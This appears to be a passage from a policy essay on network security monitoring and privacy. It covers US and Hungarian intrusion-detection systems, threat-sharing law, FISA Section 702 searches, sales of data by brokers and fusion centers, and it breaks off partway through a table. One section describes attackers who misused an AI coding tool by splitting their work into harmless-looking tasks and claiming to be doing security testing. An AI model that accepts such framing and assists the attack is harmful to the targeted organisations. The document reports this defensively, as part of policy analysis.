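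The argument holds only when one party to the communication is on a government system. If two private citizens write to each other over a private network, neither has accepted a government banner, so a national version of EINSTEIN would need a different legal basis.

EINSTEIN raised questions under the Constitution and also under the Privacy Act, the main US law on federal records about individuals, which gives people rights to see and correct what an agency holds about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the act should cover EINSTEIN, as EPIC's *Office of Legal Counsel Reaffirms Legality of Einstein 2.0* (2009) notes. DHS maintained that the act didn't cover the threat data because analysts retrieved it by security incident and never by a person's name or other identifier.

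This legal test concerns what analysts do rather than what the store allows. An indicator can be a sender's email address, which the provider then searches for in an agency's mail. DHS said that the address represents an attack rather than a person, as with a fraudulent address in a phishing email. But attackers also send mail from hijacked accounts, whose addresses belong to real people. Those people have no special procedure for challenging the record, because DHS maintains that there is no record about them.

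Between the two assessments, the sensors became more capable and the rules on passing data to the police loosened. In 2008 DHS wrote that its analysts would tell a law enforcement or intelligence agency only that an event had occurred and whom to contact about it. By 2013 DHS let its analysts, with approval from their leadership, give police information unrelated to cybersecurity if it appeared to show a violation of the law.

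### Machine learning and the move to CADS

CISA now runs machine learning on the data the sensors collect. It reported in a December 2024 inventory that its analysts process terabytes of network logs from EINSTEIN sensors every day. Unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without labelled examples of attacks, picks out trends and anomalies and helps analysts decide what to examine. The analysts can then query the data further. CISA listed the tool as already in operation and classed none of its AI uses as affecting people's rights.

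That classification is easier to defend for the alert than for the analyst's follow-up. The model flags a connection, and no official decides anything about a person from that flag alone. But the query tool analysts use to check an anomaly also lets them look at the people connected to it.

The sensors now feed a larger store called the Cyber Analytic and Data System (CADS). Federal News Network's *CISA lays out post-EINSTEIN future* (2023) reported that the agency had asked for $424.9 million to launch it. According to CISA's *Cyber Analytic and Data System*, CADS is meant to combine separate sets of cyber data in one model so that analysts can work across all of them. Combining the data helps defenders connect the traces of an attack, but privacy assessments of single sensors then describe less and less of what an analyst can find out.

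EINSTEIN's legal authority was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the date to December 11. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported in September that the House had passed the stopgap package and that President Trump was expected to sign it.

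The president's fiscal 2027 budget request gives no money to the National Cybersecurity Protection System, the program that includes EINSTEIN, according to AFCEA, a defense technology association. The sensors may keep running, since CISA already describes them as part of CADS, but the same request would cut CADS by 55%, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### The dispute over private networks

Private companies own most of the systems Americans depend on, such as power grids, banks and phone networks. In *The Cyberthreat, Government Network Operations, and the Fourth Amendment*, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith (2010) considered what it would take to defend them centrally. He imagined a law under which the National Security Agency (NSA) works with private network operators to copy and analyse the content and metadata of all communications for signs of attack, and to stop attacks as they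 happen. He thought the country might eventually adopt such a system, perhaps after a catastrophe.

Goldsmith argued that even a program this aggressive could be constitutional. Since the banner argument doesn't cover private citizens, he turned to the special needs doctrine, under which courts weigh the intrusion against the public need and look at the safeguards. He therefore made supervision central, requiring approval from Congress and credible ways to show that the NSA wasn't using its access for anything else.

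Bellovin, Bradner, Diffie and colleagues (2011), computer scientists and network engineers, replied to such proposals in *Can It Really Work?* They argued that EINSTEIN suits federal agencies because the government owns the networks, can order agencies to route their traffic through a few monitored gateways and can tell its own staff about the monitoring. Private infrastructure has far more traffic, far more connection points and many owners with different equipment. To spot an attack spread across these networks, the sensors would have to send a central point either huge amounts of data or summaries that might omit details needed to detect the attack.

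They also objected that the equipment itself would be dangerous. A device that can search everybody's packets for malware can search them for other things once someone changes its list of signatures. It would also be an attractive target, because an intruder who took it over could see the same traffic.

So far the United States has not built what Goldsmith described. The 2015 law in the U.S. Code's *Federal intrusion detection and prevention system* requires DHS to make EINSTEIN's capabilities available to any federal agency. Under a clause quoted in FindLaw's *Federal intrusion detection and prevention system*, the law doesn't authorize an internet provider to break its agreement with a customer without the customer's consent. Congress chose voluntary sharing for private companies, and another 2015 law protects them from lawsuits when they give the government threat information, according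 to Defense One.

CISA watches some private infrastructure through a program called CyberSentry, but only for operators who opt in. CISA reported in 2024 that it had begun developing anomaly detection for this data as well. The 2027 budget request would cut CyberSentry's funding by 75%, though Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA attributes the saving to better technology.

Later events have seriously weakened Goldsmith's case on effectiveness. In 2020 EINSTEIN failed to detect a major breach of federal agencies, in which intruders had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a trusted software supplier. EINSTEIN had no signature that matched the code. If the system missed this on the networks it was designed for, a national version would probably have missed it too.

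They have also made his safeguards look less reassuring. A special court approved the NSA's collection of nearly all Americans' phone records, and Congress received reports on it. Even so, the oversight board that Tene quotes did not think rules on use were enough.

The prediction that such a system wouldn't scale is harder to judge, because nobody in the United States tried to build one. Progress was slow even among federal agencies. The government had some 4,300 internet connections when it set out to cut them to 50 or fewer, and only fifteen agencies were using EINSTEIN in 2008. But processing has become much cheaper since 2011, and the website experiment by Guan and colleagues shows that a model can learn a lot from backbone traffic without reading any content. A national system that stores and analyses flow records now looks feasible. Reading the contents of everyone's packets has become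 less useful, because most packets are encrypted.

Goldsmith was right that voluntary protection leaves gaps. A small water company may not opt in to any program, and AI has made such a company cheaper to attack. But EINSTEIN's record gives little reason to think central monitoring would help it more than replacing its old equipment would.

Some ways of monitoring a large network reveal less about its users. In *Zero Botnets*, Kepner, Bernays, Buckley and colleagues (2021) proposed an "observe, pursue, counter" approach to botnets, which are groups of hijacked machines that criminals control as a unit. Observatories would look for botnet activity in large-scale traffic patterns, investigators would trace it to the machines that control the botnet, and organisations with the legal authority would shut those machines down.

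Analysts at the observatories mainly need to know which addresses exchange traffic, and they can do much of this work with coded addresses and no content. The difficulty arises in the pursuit, when someone has to turn a code back into a real address. A control server usually belongs to criminals or their hosting company, but the hijacked machines are often cameras and routers in people's homes. The proposal doesn't settle who should be allowed to decode addresses, though it limits the question to a small part of the traffic. Japan's rules for monitoring its backbone, discussed later, deal with the same step in law.

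### Hungary's store of decrypted traffic

Hungary runs a central network intrusion detection system, called the Early Warning System, on its government's own backbone, the National Telecommunications Backbone Network. The system operates under a 2020 government decree and covers public administration, not the general public's internet connections. Hungary's cyber security institute, the Nemzeti Kiberbiztonsági Intézet, describes it in a 2026 paper, *A központosított NIDS a Nemzeti Távközlési Gerinchálózatban*.

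Network switches send the sensor a copy of the protected government systems' traffic. Suricata, an open-source detector, checks the copy against signatures and produces alerts and flow records, which analysts search in a dashboard. Another program, Arkime, records the packets themselves, so an analyst who finds a suspicious alert can go back to the original communication.

Unlike EINSTEIN 2, the system keeps this full packet capture, in decrypted form, for two weeks whether or not a signature matched. The institute acknowledges that this exposes the text and attachments of emails, and files that people transfer. Web requests show the exact page and sometimes the requester's IP address, even when the request passes through a relay. The store could therefore hold data about citizens who use a monitored government service as well as about staff.

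Investigators can search old traffic for an attack they have only just learned of, as in the NCSA break-in, and here they can also see what the attackers stole. Smaller public bodies also get free monitoring that they couldn't afford on their own.

But the institute says the system can help with more than attacks, including faulty configurations, tests of new software, and suspected misconduct or corruption, such as when someone looks up data without permission and sends it outside. Fighting corruption was a purpose from the start, and the project that paid for the system had the reduction of corruption in its title. An official who misuses a database is a legitimate target, but finding one is closer to policing than to stopping malware, and the evidence comes from a store that also holds everyone else's email.

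The institute names several safeguards:

- The system may examine only traffic that it has permission to examine.
- It works on a copy and can't block or alter anything.
- Packet captures are available for only two weeks.
- An alert is a reason for experts to look and doesn't establish that an incident happened.
- In misconduct cases, the data can't serve as proof on its own, and investigators have to read it together with other logs and expert findings.

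Most of these protect against errors and outages. Only the limits on permission and time restrict what an analyst can learn about a person, and the institute mentions no court, regulator or outside auditor that checks the searches. The lack of an outside check is more serious here than at a stand-alone CERT because the institute is part of the Special Service for National Security, which carries out covert surveillance for other Hungarian agencies.

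The institute proposes to modernize the software, rank alerts better and send them directly to the SIEM systems of the bodies it protects. It also wants mobile sensors that it can place temporarily, for instance near a group of infected servers. It says it aims to get answers faster from existing data, not to produce more data. But the mobile sensors would reach traffic that never crosses the backbone.

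The Hungarian system supports the warning by Bellovin and colleagues about surveillance capability. It is a weak test of their doubts about scale, because the government owns the network here too.

### Why encryption moves monitoring to the ends

The Hungarian store is so revealing because the traffic is decrypted. The Nemzeti Kiberbiztonsági Intézet writes that its analysts typically see little beyond metadata when traffic stays encrypted. A government can decrypt traffic to its own services because it holds the keys, but an internet provider doesn't have the keys to its customers' connections, so the same sensor on a public backbone would reveal far less.

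A defender who wants to read the content has to monitor either the user's device or the service at the other end, the two places where it is readable. Remote work is another reason to monitor there. When a laptop at home connects directly to a cloud service, its traffic bypasses the agency's gateway, but the endpoint agent is still on the laptop.

The move also makes sense for detection, since endpoint records proved far more than network records in the test by Wang and colleagues. Its effects on privacy are mixed. A state loses the ability to read a whole country's traffic from a few cables, which is a real gain. But a few vendors now collect endpoint records, which are more personal, from many organisations. In July 2024 a faulty update from one of these vendors, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate, which gives an idea of how many devices one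 company's agent can reach.

### AI companies that screen prompts

An AI company is a newer kind of observer at the far end of the connection. TLS encrypts a prompt on its way to the company, but the model has to process it in readable form. If an attacker asks a model to write malware or search a network for weaknesses, the company can see the attack being prepared before any victim's sensor could detect it.

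Companies screen for misuse with classifiers, which are smaller models or other automated checks that score prompts and answers. A high score can lead to a refusal, a review by staff or a closed account. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool against about thirty organisations. It judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state, banned the accounts, and notified victims and the authorities. Monitoring any single government network would not have revealed the whole campaign.

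The same case shows why screening tends to require stored records. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time, and told the model they were doing legitimate security testing. To recognise such a campaign, a company has to connect many prompts from the same account. As with grouped network records, the result is a history that someone can search by user. Innocent traffic is also unusually hard to tell from attacks, since security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers.

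Under its published terms in 2025, OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for its programming interface, which could include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's terms that year allowed it to keep conversations that its classifiers had flagged for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A wrongly flagged conversation could therefore be kept much longer than an ordinary one, so false alarms increase how much innocent material a company stores as well as how much its staff read.

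This position is among the most intrusive in the table by coverage and content. People tell a chatbot about their health, their work and their marriages, usually while logged in to an account. An employee who would once have looked up the Alcoholics Anonymous website at lunch may now describe a drinking problem to a chatbot in full sentences. Some business customers can arrange for a provider to store nothing after it has answered. The provider can still check each prompt as it arrives, but it has less evidence for detecting an attack spread over a hundred prompts.

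## How security data comes to be shared, searched and sold for other purposes

Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. An AI company that stores no records has none to pass on, but most security systems do store them, and people who have no part in stopping attacks may want them. Secondary use usually takes four steps. First, an organisation stores records with names, account details or addresses attached. Second, it makes them searchable. Third, it shares them, or sells access to them, for a purpose as broad as "security". Fourth, someone searches them to learn about a person instead of an attack.

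### How one record travels

Suppose criminals have planted malware on the Alcoholics Anonymous website, and an employee visits it at lunch. Security software on the employee's laptop logs the username, the machine, the time, the site's name and the address of its server. The log goes to the employer's security information and event management (SIEM) system, along with everyone else's.

A week later, a security company warns that the site is infected. An analyst searches the SIEM for the site's name and gets a list of every employee who visited it. The analyst needs the list because their laptops may be infected, but it also identifies staff who may be worried about their drinking.

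The employer then reports the attack to the government. Other defenders need the name of the infected site, a fingerprint of the malicious file and the address of the server that controls it, but not the employee's name. If the analyst sends only the technical details, the employee's record stays at the company. But if the analyst attaches the raw log to save time, the agency also receives the username, and an investigator there who is interested in that employee for another reason can search for it.

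The log line stays the same at every stage, but the people who can search it and the questions they ask change. If the employee was working from home, the internet provider may also have kept a separate flow record of the visit, with the household's IP address. Some providers give such records to security companies in return for help against attacks.

### What companies may share under the 2015 act

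In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 governs how companies share security data with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the act lets companies share threat information with the government and with each other. It protects them from certain lawsuits over this sharing and over monitoring their systems as the act allows. Sharing is voluntary, and public-records laws don't apply to what companies share.

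The act covers "cyber threat indicators", which it defines as information necessary to describe or identify things such as malicious scanning, security weaknesses, ways of tricking a user into letting an attacker in, the channels attackers use to control malware, and the harm an attack caused, including a description of any stolen data. The definition also includes any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it. The infected site's name clearly qualifies. The employee's username normally wouldn't, but it might if the attacker had taken over the account.

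Before sharing data, a company must by statute remove information that is not directly related to a threat and that it knows, at the time of sharing, identifies a specific person. It may use software to do this. Personal data that is directly related to a threat, such as the address that sent a phishing email, can stay. The Congressional Research Service summarises the rule more broadly, as a duty to remove personal information before sharing.

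Once an agency has an indicator, it may use it for more than cyber defense. The act also allows federal agencies to use indicators to:

- respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and prosecute related offenses;
- investigate and prosecute serious threats to children;
- investigate and prosecute identity theft, computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

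State and local governments may use the indicators they receive for the same purposes. DHS automatically passes the indicators it receives to several other departments, including Defense, which includes the NSA, and Justice, which includes the FBI. But agencies may not use indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, so in this respect the act protects the companies that share data better than the people the data may describe.

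Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and one of the main opponents of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015, called it "a surveillance bill by another name". Critics objected that police could get personal data without a warrant and use it in cases unrelated to network attacks. Supporters answered that companies facing the same attackers needed to warn each other without fear of being sued.

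So far there is little public evidence of the abuse that critics feared. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews have not found personal information shared in violation of the act. Those reviews measure compliance with a fairly narrow duty, so they can't show whether that duty is strict enough. But the government's automated sharing program mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, so it probably carries far less personal data than you might expect from the list of permitted uses.

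The current dispute over renewing the act is mostly about online speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long-term extension. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups are asking Congress to extend the act's protections.

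The act has lapsed several times since September 2025, which provides a rough test of how much sharing depends on it. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining. The lapses were short, and companies could expect Congress to renew the act, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if it ended permanently.

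Daniel also wants Congress to update the act for AI, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Evidence of such an attack would probably include prompts from many linked accounts, so an expanded definition could bring chatbot records into a sharing system built around things like malicious addresses. The Congressional Research Service also raises the possibility of requiring cloud providers and security companies to share information. That would affect privacy more, because these companies hold records about the staff and customers of many other organisations.

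The act is currently set to expire on December 11, 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on December 8 the House introduced a bill to fund the government through March 19 that would also extend the act.

### Looking for attacks in foreign intelligence

Some of the government's indicators come from classified collection. One important source has been Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies without a separate court order for each target. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which oversees the intelligence agencies, estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also get the messages Americans send to those targets.

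In mid-2012, Justice Department lawyers secretly approved using the program to look for cyberattacks. *New Snowden Documents Reveal Secret Memos Expanding Spying* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2015) disclosed the decision, drawing on files leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The decision allowed the NSA to search international internet traffic for IP addresses and "cybersignatures", patterns associated with computer intrusions, as long as it could tie them to a foreign government.

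An email address usually belongs to one person, but many people's traffic can contain the same malicious code. A search for that code can also capture what the attacker steals. If a hacker copies a company's email to a server that the NSA is watching, the NSA gets a copy too. According to an internal document that Angwin and colleagues obtained, hacker signatures "pull in a lot".

According to a 2010 training document, an NSA lawyer suggested keeping stolen data out of the agency's regular store so that analysts working on unrelated matters couldn't search it. The reporters couldn't establish whether the NSA or the FBI had adopted any such limit.

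The NSA wanted broader authority because it often couldn't tell who was behind an intrusion. An agency newsletter described a "huge collection gap" and plans to ask the surveillance court for permission to look for any malicious activity, whoever was responsible. A former senior intelligence official told the reporters that the government never made the request. The program still seems to have no separate legal category for cyber threats. For 2025, ODNI lists the categories as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, foreign governments and drug trafficking.

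### The FBI's 3.4 million searches

The FBI could search its part of the Section 702 collection for Americans without a warrant. ODNI (2022) published a count of these searches for the first time, "fewer than 3,394,053" for the year to November 2021. About 1.9 million of them concerned potential victims of foreign hackers who had tried to break into critical infrastructure. ODNI's next report, which covers 2022, attributes those 1.9 million searches to "one particular investigation".

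An official told reporters that the authorities had "identified a pool of potential victims" and searched the collection for them, according to UPI (2022). The FBI ran these searches in large batches, entering many names, phone numbers, email addresses or other terms at once with a single justification. The Justice Department reviewed the batches and found they complied with the rules.

Both figures are genuine, but neither counts people. One American might account for ten search terms, and some terms belonged to companies. If one term in a batch concerned an American, the FBI's system labelled the whole batch as searches for Americans. The original method also counted a term each time someone used it. For the 2022 report, the FBI switched to counting each term once and recalculated the earlier years.

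| Year to November | Original count | Each term counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Not given | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Not given | 5,518 |
| 2025 | Not given | 7,413 |

CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) provides the figures from 2023 on. Removing repeats reduced the 2020 total by 36% but the 2021 total by only 13%, as one would expect if the extra searches came from a long list of different victims. The new count is better for comparing years, but it still overstates searches for Americans because of how the system labels batches.

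The hacking investigation accounts for about 1.9 million searches in 2021 under the original count, or roughly nine tenths of that year's increase. The remaining 1.5 million or so still exceed the total for the year before. Searching the collection for Americans was already routine before the investigation began.

The later fall is partly due to a change in software settings. Before mid-2021, some FBI systems included Section 702 data in searches by default, so agents could search it without realising. The FBI then made users choose to include it and required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 terms or more. The monthly average number of searches fell substantially after these changes. Agents who don't need the data are much less likely to search it if they have to choose to include it.

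The low recent figures may also omit some searches. The Justice Department's inspector general found that agents had used a filter to pick out people in contact with a target, and that the FBI hadn't tracked these searches. Privacy advocates say the searches should have been counted. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told CyberScoop that most of them would probably have complied with the rules anyway, but acknowledged that nobody has the data to be sure.

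The government had collected the messages to learn about foreign targets, and the FBI's 1.9 million searches put them to a secondary, protective use by looking for people those targets might have attacked. The searches don't show that cyber investigations became a way into ordinary policing. In the year to November 2021, FBI staff reviewed the results of only 12 searches for Americans that aimed solely to find evidence of a crime. ODNI reported no criminal investigations of Americans, outside national security, that the FBI had opened because of Section 702 data that year. Reviewers found four instances in which staff had read results without the court order the law required. In 2024 Congress ended most searches made solely to find evidence of a crime.

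### After the lapse

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that talks had been moving toward a three-year extension until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the program while Pulte was his choice.

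Collection still continues because the law keeps existing court authorizations in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, a policy institute that favors stronger limits on surveillance, dates the latest approval to March 17, 2026, which lets collection run until March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate order for each target and probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. That would be easier to show for an address already linked to a foreign government than in a search for malware whose owner nobody has identified.

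In November the heads of the main intelligence bodies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the Section 702 program. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to restore it through the annual defense bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the program, takes office. More than 25 civil society groups objected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They want agents to get a warrant or other court order before searching Americans' private messages. Matishak reports that as of December 8, senators were still negotiating a year-end package that could include Section 702.

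Searches for victims are hard to fit under a warrant rule. A warrant normally requires probable cause, and a hospital whose network hackers may have entered isn't suspected of anything. A warrant amendment that failed on a tied House vote in 2024 would have exempted searches that used a known attack signature to find the recipients of malware. An analyst could have searched for the malicious code without a warrant, but would have needed one to search for a named person unless another exception applied. The exemption might not have covered a long list of victims' names and email addresses like the FBI's in 2021.

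### Team Cymru's flow records

Agencies can also buy records that they might otherwise need a court order to demand. The groups that want a warrant rule call this the data broker loophole and want Congress to close it. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that the issue "has nothing to do with" Section 702. The purchases do rest on different law, but they can supply information about a person's connections similar to what Section 702 collection supplies.

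Team Cymru, a US security company, gives internet providers threat information in exchange for flow records. It combines the records into a searchable product that can show which addresses exchanged traffic with a suspicious server. The news site Motherboard reported on the arrangement in 2021. *netflow in the core used for surveillance* (Nussbacher, 2021), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, was one response. Another engineer on the list had asked AT&T, Comcast and other providers to say that they didn't take part, which suggests that the practice was not well known even inside the industry.

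Nussbacher pointed out that the data had also protected people. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates spyware, had credited three months of Team Cymru's traffic data with a breakthrough in its work on Candiru, an Israeli spyware company. The researchers started from Candiru's servers and used the traffic records to identify the first victim. The same method could be used to find a journalist who had contacted a particular server.

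In 2022 Motherboard found that the US Navy, Army, Cyber Command and a defense counterintelligence agency had together paid at least $3.5 million for a government version called Augury. Procurement documents described more than 550 collection points around the world and at least 100 billion new records a day. They also listed some packet captures, including email traffic, and data on web addresses and cookies. The company replied that the product offered only limited samples and contained no subscriber information to tie records to users. Lack of subscriber information makes it harder to identify users, but an agency may be able to get a subscriber's name from the internet provider.

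The documents show which data the agencies could search, but not what they looked for. In 2022, Senator Wyden disclosed a whistleblower's complaint about purchases by the Navy's criminal investigators, which suggests that interest in the data went beyond network defense. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the agency bought flow data on Americans' internet connections, including purely domestic ones. He said the data was important for cyber defense but didn't name the seller. No regulator is known to have penalized Team Cymru for selling such data, and buying it was generally legal.

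### Neustar's DNS lookups

Neustar, another US company, ran DNS services, so it could see which domain names its customers' machines looked up. Researchers at Georgia Tech, a public university, used such data to trace cyberattacks. In 2016, some of the people with access to it used it to look into a political question.

The main public account comes from John Durham, a special counsel whom the Justice Department appointed to examine the origins of its investigation into Donald Trump and Russia. Durham alleged that Rodney Joffe, a Neustar executive, had used his access to internet data and asked researchers to look for links between Trump and Russia. They found lookups that seemed to connect a mail server used by Trump's company with Alfa Bank, a Russian bank. Joffe's lawyer, Michael Sussmann, who had also worked for Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, took the findings to the FBI, which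 investigated and found no secret channel.

Durham also alleged that the researchers had drawn on lookups from the White House, where Neustar provided DNS service. Joffe's representatives replied that he had lawful access to the data and had acted out of concern about national security. Prosecutors never charged Joffe. They charged Sussmann with lying to the FBI about whom he represented, so his trial didn't decide whether anyone had misused the DNS data. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

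A tool for finding malware needs little change to be used for politics. Malware analysts check which machines looked up a suspicious domain name, and the researchers did the same for a domain name connected to a presidential candidate. They didn't need the contents of any emails, and their weak result still set off an FBI inquiry and years of political argument.

Wyden later asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Neustar's sale of DNS data to Georgia Tech. He alleged that some of the data came from users of a public resolver whose previous owner had promised not to sell it. He also alleged that the Justice Department and the FBI had asked the researchers to run particular searches. By the end of 2024, the FTC had not announced a case against Neustar.

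### Avast's browsing histories

Antivirus software and browser extensions from the Czech company Avast checked the pages people visited for threats, and some of the products promised to block tracking. According to an FTC complaint that led to a penalty, Avast also kept the browsing records and, from 2014 to 2020, sold them through its subsidiary Jumpshot to more than 100 other companies. Jumpshot built up more than eight petabytes of browsing data.

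Avast said it removed identifying details before passing the data on. The FTC found this inadequate, because many records kept an identifier for each browser along with exact times, web addresses and the user's city. A buyer could follow one browser from page to page. If the user opened a social media profile or made a purchase, someone with matching records might work out who they were. One sample the FTC described included visits to a paper on breast cancer symptoms and to a dating site.

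Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, after Motherboard and PCMag reported on the sales. The FTC's 2024 order required Avast to pay $16.5 million and delete the data it had given Jumpshot, along with any algorithms built from that data. It also banned Avast from selling or licensing browsing data from its own products for advertising. The Czech data protection authority fined Avast the equivalent of about €14 million the same year.

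The FTC's order came four years after the sales had stopped, and it depended largely on Avast having broken a promise. The FTC accused Avast of misleading its users and selling their data without adequate notice or consent, so a company that discloses its sales and gets consent would be harder to punish on those grounds. The requirement to delete algorithms is still valuable, because it stops a company from deleting the original records while keeping what it learned from them.

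### What AI changes

In all of these cases, someone still had to choose what to look for and read the results. Few people had time to do that, which protected most people in the data. Justice Samuel Alito made this point more generally in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a Supreme Court case about GPS tracking. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy "were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police rarely followed anyone for a month because it took a whole team of officers.

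AI can quickly read the large amounts of information about people that digital records have made easy to collect. As an illustration, suppose that each of the FBI's 1.9 million victim searches had returned something that took an analyst five minutes to examine, although many may have returned nothing. Reading it all would have taken about 158,000 hours, or nearly 80 years of full-time work. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed around the clock could finish in a week. An agency that once had to choose which leads to follow may therefore soon be able to follow all of them.

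Some of this is already documented. CISA uses machine learning on network logs, and Wang and colleagues showed that agents can follow an intruder from one record to the next. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 investigation by the London campaign group Privacy International, quotes a 2024 article in which the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said they used AI to help "identify key information in a sea of data". It also cites press reports from 2025 that the US government was using AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students.

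Outsiders can mostly only infer how far agencies use AI specifically on security data. Privacy International concludes that agencies can probably use AI to map relationships and predict movements, but acknowledges that it had to piece its account together from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. No public record shows that an agency has used AI agents to profile citizens from Team Cymru's flow records or data collected under Section 702.

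An agent built to trace an intruder could probably trace an ordinary person too, though this is also an inference. If an operator gave an agent like the one in the APT27 test the employee's username and asked what that person did last Friday, it could search the employer's logs in much the same way and find the lunchtime visit to the Alcoholics Anonymous site, without a new tool. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a request, and a model might refuse it or an access rule might block it.

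An agent could also be wrong about the person, since the agents Wang and colleagues tested often missed evidence in the logs. An investigator asking about one employee can check the answer against other evidence. If an agency asks the same question about a million people, nobody has time to check most of the answers. Because nearly all of those people would be innocent, even a small error rate would wrongly put thousands under suspicion.

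On the other hand, software can record every query an agent makes, while what a human analyst notices in passing is harder to record. An agent could also check the employee's laptop for malware and report only whether it was infected, without showing colleagues the browsing history. Whether AI exposes people more or less therefore depends on which questions it may answer and what it must leave out of its answers.

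The published counts may miss searches run by AI agents. ODNI counts searches that use an American's name, number or other identifier. An agent searching for addresses that contacted a suspicious server doesn't start with an American's identifier, even if many of the addresses it finds belong to Americans. The surveillance court reportedly ruled in 2026 that using a filter to look for information on Americans counts as a search, and CyberScoop reported that the administration planned to appeal. If an agent's follow-up steps don't count either, the official total could stay in the thousands while software reads the messages of far more people.

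## What fusion centers show about mixing cyber defense with policing

When a company reports an attack to an agency, someone can remove names from the data before the agency receives it. In a US fusion center, the people who handle cyber reports may share an office and databases with police investigators, so the data may reach investigators with the names still in it.

States began opening fusion centers after the September 11 attacks because police and federal agencies had failed to share what they knew. A 2007 law gave DHS the job of supporting them. Clark, in *States Defend Counterterrorism 'Fusion Centers' After Harsh Senate Report*, counted 77 centers in 2012, and there are now about 80. State and local governments own and run them, but much of the money comes from federal grants. A typical center houses state and city police, analysts, and staff from the FBI and DHS. Because few places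 have much terrorism to investigate, most centers expanded to cover all crimes, and many also deal with floods and other emergencies.

### From a tip to a federal database

Suppose a county's IT manager notices an odd login and tells the local fusion center. An analyst there checks whether the login fits a national list of suspicious behaviors, which includes attempts to compromise an organization's computers. The analyst may also look up any name or address in the tip in police databases. If the tip passes this review, the center enters it in eGuardian, an FBI system that other agencies can search, and an FBI-led terrorism task force decides whether to investigate.

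To be shared, a suspicious activity report has to describe behavior that is "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or other crime. This is a lower standard than federal rules normally require. A federally funded police intelligence system may usually store information about a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. A federal appeals court upheld the lower standard in 2019.

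Reports can also go through DHS. Its officers at the centers draft raw intelligence reports, and headquarters staff review the drafts before sending them to other intelligence agencies.

In 2015 the Justice Department and DHS published guidance on adding cyber work to fusion centers' existing duties. That May, New Jersey's governor created the New Jersey Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Cell by executive order. The cell is part of the state's Office of Homeland Security and Preparedness and works from the fusion center that the State Police run near Trenton. It helps defend the state government's networks, warns businesses and residents about attacks, and takes reports from victims. Since 2023, state law has required public bodies and government contractors to report cyber incidents to the homeland security office within 72 hours. The office also collects tips about suspicious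 people and shares them with the FBI.

This is convenient for a small school district with no security staff, because it has one place to call and the police can start investigating at once if criminals are holding its files for ransom. But an incident report can contain usernames, emails and the name of an employee someone suspects. The office's own rules mostly determine whether an investigator may use these details in another case. No such misuse has come to light in New Jersey, but outsiders would find it hard to detect because the 2023 law exempts the incident reports from public-records requests.

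### The Illinois water pump

*Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* (Zetter, 2011), published in *Wired*, reconstructs the best-documented mistake involving a fusion center and network data. In June 2011 someone at the Curran Gardner water district, near Springfield, Illinois, called Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up its control system, and asked him to look at some charts of past data. Mimlitz was on a family vacation in Russia but didn't mention that he was there. He logged in with his own account, looked at the charts and changed nothing. The system logged his username next to a Russian IP address.

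On November 8 a water pump failed. The district called a computer repairman, who went through the logs and found the Russian address. The district told the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees rural water systems, out of what a district trustee called "an abundance of caution". From there the information reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, the state's fusion center.

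On November 10 the center released a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that an intruder from Russia had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out. It assumed that a hacker had stolen Mimlitz's password. Zetter couldn't establish whether the repairman or the center first drew this conclusion.

At least six checks could have stopped the error or limited the damage:

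| When | Who could have checked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| June | The water district | It had no record that the foreign login was legitimate |
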